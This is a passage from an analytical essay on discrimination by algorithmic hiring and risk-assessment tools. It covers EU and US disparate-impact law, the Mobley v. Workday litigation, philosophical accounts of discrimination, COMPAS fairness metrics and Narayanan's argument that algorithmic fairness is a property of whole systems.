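EU law generally allows an employer to justify indirect discrimination, but an employer can usually justify direct discrimination by race or sex only if it reflects a genuine requirement of the job. Age is an exception, because the EU's employment directive lets member states permit different treatment by age if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Ferrer and colleagues' argument about context is therefore easier to defend for a tool that favours young people than for one that favours white people. Once applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there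 was none, which helps applicants who cannot see inside the tool.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the providers of high-risk systems, including most tools for selecting job applicants. Article 10 requires their data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. To detect and correct bias, providers may, as an exception, process sensitive data such as ethnicity under strict safeguards.

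The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed allowing providers and users of other AI systems to process sensitive data for the same purpose. The anti-discrimination directives apply regardless of that timetable and cover hiring decisions made with or without AI.

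### The four-fifths rule

A court will take a disparity as evidence of discrimination only if it is large enough. Ferrer and colleagues note that the EU has set no strict threshold. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against employment discrimination, introduced the four-fifths rule in 1978. Under this rule, if a protected group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the comparison group's, the difference may count as initial evidence of adverse impact.

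If a tool selects 40% of women and 60% of men, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The tool would have to select at least 48% of the women to meet the threshold. Failing the rule does not prove discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the practice.

The ratio does not account for the number of people involved. US courts have also used the Castaneda rule, under which the number selected from the protected group should not be more than three standard deviations below the number expected from random selection. If half the applicants are women and n people are selected, the expected number of women is n/2 and the standard deviation is about √(n/4).

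| Applicants of each sex | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Standard deviations below the expected number of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 46% | 0.92 | 4.1 |

The small company fails the four-fifths rule, although selecting one more woman and one fewer man would have made the rates equal. The largest company passes, although its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Castaneda's rule is better for ruling out chance, and the four-fifths rule is better for judging whether a gap is large enough to matter, so an auditor should report both.

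Employers can also get different results from the same decisions by grouping them differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two kinds of job at a company. The company selects 60 men and 30 women for the first kind, and 40 men and 60 women for the second. Overall it selects 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.9, but for the first kind of job the ratio is 0.5. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford University research in which a hiring tool could pass an aggregate bias audit and still systematically screen out some applicants.

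A hiring process can fail even when each of its stages passes. If a screening tool and the interviews that follow each have a ratio of 0.85, the whole process has a ratio of 0.72. A process can also pass when one of its stages fails, if the employer compensates at the interview stage for a discriminatory test. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a satisfactory overall result does not excuse such a test, because the test has already excluded individual people. A vendor whose tool screens applicants at the first stage therefore cannot safely rely on the employer's overall hiring figures.

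### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's guidance on assessing the adverse impact of AI in hiring is also no longer on its website.

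In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the Office reasoned that the guidelines allow liability for effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to consider race. In the Office's view, disparate-impact law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

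The Office proposed changes to all three steps of the traditional test. Applicants would have to show that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. The employer would need only a rational or convenient practice with a valid purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed to relate to the job. Any alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well, so applicants could not rely on a tool that halved the gap between men and women but predicted performance slightly less accurately. Few hiring tools would fail the revised test, because a company can nearly always use a pattern in its own records to claim a rational purpose.

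Other agencies have followed. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. That autumn, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths rule comes from EEOC guidelines that are also decades old, so it may lose its official status, although courts and auditors could keep using it.

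The statutes are still in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading of it. Applicants can still sue, and states such as California have their own laws. But applicants now have to pay for evidence that a federal agency might once have gathered for them.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent private lawsuit is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes, and that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

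Workday does not employ the people it screens, so the court had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The argument succeeded largely because of how much the software allegedly automates, so it might fail for a tool that only applies an employer's own criteria.

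In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, but Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) points out that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" and that one of its features rates applicants' skills as a strong, good, fair or low match for a job. She held that even if employers give the system's recommendations different weight, the applicants share the common question of whether it has a disparate impact on people over 40. At that stage Mobley needed only plausible allegations, so the order is not a finding that the tools discriminate.

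Several rulings in 2026 allowed the case to continue. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the applicants' disparate-impact claims under that law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

The June ruling may matter most for other vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday may be directly liable for its own conduct, even towards applicants in other states. Lin also let one plaintiff proceed with a claim that the tools use signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability.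 She decided only that the plaintiff could add these allegations, not whether they were true. Workday told reporters that its technology uses job qualifications and not protected traits, but that does not answer a claim that it uses proxies for those traits.

Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that in September the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. By then more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and also asked Lin to break up the age group. The court is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

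In its filings, Workday focuses on causation. It argues that for most of the people who joined the case, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from the rejections alone, but it does not show that the features had no effect. That would require comparing selection rates by age.

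Suppose 8% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones get interviews where the features are off, compared with 5% and 10% where they are on. The ratio of the older group's interview rate to the younger group's falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If the employers and jobs were otherwise similar, this would be good evidence that the features caused part of the disparity. But Workday says the data in the case do not include applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. If that is right, leaving age, a protected attribute, out of the records has made it harder to prove whether Workday discriminated.

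### Whether discrimination requires a state of mind

The legal argument over disparate impact is partly about whether discrimination requires intent. Philosophers disagree about this too, and software makes the disagreement more pressing, because a model that ranks CVs has no attitude towards the people it ranks.

According to mental-state accounts, which Buijsman and Couceiro summarise in *Discrimination & Equity*, discrimination requires systematic animosity or preference towards a group. Any discrimination by the hiring tool must then come from people, such as a developer who wants fewer women hired or supervisors whose hostility affected their ratings. If nobody involved has such an attitude, the tool does not discriminate, however many women it wrongly rejects. An employer who learns of the problem and keeps using the tool is harder to classify, because this may show indifference rather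 than hostility.

Weaker accounts require only that someone allows group membership to play a role in the decision. They cover the case of the Los Angeles pension fund, and Buijsman and Couceiro think they also cover algorithms that disadvantage a group even though their developers bear it no ill will. These accounts seem to fit machine learning better, since developers may have no opinion about a proxy they have never noticed.

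On harm-based accounts, such as the one Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), discrimination is wrong, when it is wrong, because it makes people worse off. A system without intentions can do that, but it is hard to decide what to compare people's situation with. Suppose recruiters used to select 30% of women and 60% of men, and a new tool selects 40% of women and 60% of men. Women are better off than under the old process but worse off than they would be under a fair one. On these accounts, it is also hard to explain what is wrong with discrimination that does no harm, as when a prejudiced employer rejects someone who then finds a better job.

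Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that wrongful discrimination demeans people, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act does this depends on its meaning in a particular society, with its history of mistreating certain groups, not on what the person intended. An abandoned Amazon tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's" could therefore demean women although nobody planned it. The alphabetical delay in Toronto's online classes, which fell disproportionately on one ethnic group, harmed children but probably did not demean them. It is less clear whether one weight among millions in a network can express anything if nobody ever sees it. One answer is that the meaning lies in the employer's use of the tool, which applicants experience.

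Another approach is based on whether people could control the feature that counts against them. Buijsman and Couceiro illustrate it with car insurance. If drivers of red cars have more accidents, an insurer may charge everyone with a red car more, including careful drivers, who cannot control how other people drive. Charging smokers more for health insurance is different, because smoking itself raises the risk. Taken strictly, this principle would make nearly every hiring tool discriminatory, since each applicant's score depends on how earlier employees with similar features performed. Buijsman and Couceiro accept that the distinction is hard to make, partly because people's circumstances influence their choices.

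I don't expect these accounts to agree about the hiring tool with slanted ratings. A mental-state theorist would look for prejudice among the supervisors, a harm theorist would count the women who lost jobs, and Hellman would ask what marking women down means in that society. But all of the accounts give an employer a reason to stop using the ratings once it knows how they came about.

### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

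People who agree that a system should not disadvantage a group may still disagree about how to measure the disadvantage. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, the tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records from Broward County in Florida. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. ProPublica's main finding was that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score corresponded to a similar rate of reoffending in both groups. Both claims are true of ProPublica's data.

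| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Precision: share of those flagged who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Miss rate: share of reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |
| False alarm rate: share of non-reoffenders flagged | 45% | 23% |

The measures are connected. Let p be a group's base rate, v the precision and m the miss rate. The tool correctly flags a share p(1 − m) of the whole group. Since a share v of all flags are correct, the flags make up p(1 − m)/v of the group, and the wrong ones make up p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false alarm rate:

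f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m, only the first factor can differ between them, and it rises with the base rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the precision is 70% and the miss rate 30% for both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 60 |
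| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 7.5% |

No adjustment can remove this gap while precision and miss rates stay equal across the groups, unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool never raises a false alarm. If developers raised the false alarm rate in the second group to 30% and kept the miss rate at 30%, the tool would flag 240 non-reoffenders there along with the 140 reoffenders. Only 37% of its flags in that group would be correct.

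The arithmetic accounts for only part of the gap in COMPAS's false alarm rates, because its miss rates were far from equal. If the tool had missed 28% of white reoffenders too, with the same precision as before, its false alarm rate for white defendants would have been about 32%, leaving a gap of 13 percentage points. The other 9 points arose because the tool missed a much larger share of white reoffenders, which the formula did not require.

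A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the false alarm rate, because it is the risk that someone like them gets a wrong label. A judge who reads the label needs to know how often it is correct. If this differed between groups, a judge who treated the label the same way for everyone would be too harsh on one group. The false alarm rate can also fall without anyone being better off. If the police arrested another 500 people from the first group who posed little risk, and the tool flagged none of them, the group's rate would fall from 30% to 15%.

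Equal precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the recorded base rate. Where police watch one group more closely, more of its reoffending leads to an arrest, so the tool's flags for that group will look more accurate, relative to the other group's, than they are. The four-fifths rule would add another standard, one that ignores outcomes. In the example with equal precision, the tool leaves 50% of one group and 80% of the other unflagged, a ratio of 0.63, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

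So nobody can make COMPAS "unbiased" until someone chooses between these standards or accepts a compromise. I think the false alarm rate should carry particular weight where a flag can put someone in jail, but that is a judgement about how bad it is to jail people wrongly, and it can't be derived from the formula.

### Whether an algorithm alone can be fair

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution and the people who act on the scores. He thinks much of this debate wrongly focuses on whether the algorithm by itself is fair, a question he calls "effectively a category error".

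He asks what we would think if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be using predictions to jail people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants would still struggle to challenge their scores. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson surveyed people who chose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, equalising COMPAS's error rates would only distribute unjustified detention more evenly.

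Kentucky's use of risk scores in bail decisions is direct evidence that an algorithm's own statistics can be a poor guide to its effects. Stevenson found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when the state introduced the scores, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within a county, both groups gained about equally, and no test of the scores alone would have predicted the statewide gap. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants and an urban county has 500 of each. If release rates rise by 20 percentage points in the rural county and 5 in the urban one, white defendants gain 14.6 points on average and Black defendants 7.5.

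Narayanan objects that hiring audits look for bias in tools that may not work at all. He knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the picture, the video interview tool Retorio gave the same person a much higher score. A tool that scored people at random would pass the four-fifths rule in any large sample, but it would give nobody a good reason for their rejection. Narayanan thinks such tools demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. Employers mostly use them for low-paid work in shops and call centres, which an audit that compares groups within one tool will not detect.

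Some of the worst failures were procedural. Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and without a chance to appeal, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Equal error rates across groups would not have helped a family that had no way to correct its file. Narayanan notes that institutions resist appeals more than statistical fixes because appeals need staff, and they automated largely to save on staff.

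His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He accepts that pressure over discrimination led British police to change a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas. He also regards unequal error rates as a useful warning, though he would never require a model to equalise them. The health-cost algorithm is a stronger counterexample than any of his own, because researchers found its fault by analysing its scores and its label, and could largely repair it. "Category error" is therefore too strong a term, since measuring an algorithm can reveal a real injustice, even though a good result doesn't rule one out.

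Narayanan is more persuasive about who should decide how much disparity to accept. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said it based the choice on cost and efficiency. According to an investigation, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying area. Researchers could define a fairness measure to support almost any response, from leaving the map unchanged to equalising coverage completely. Narayanan thinks the choice among these responses should be made through democratic politics, because it depends on how far a company should make up for a history of segregation it did not cause.
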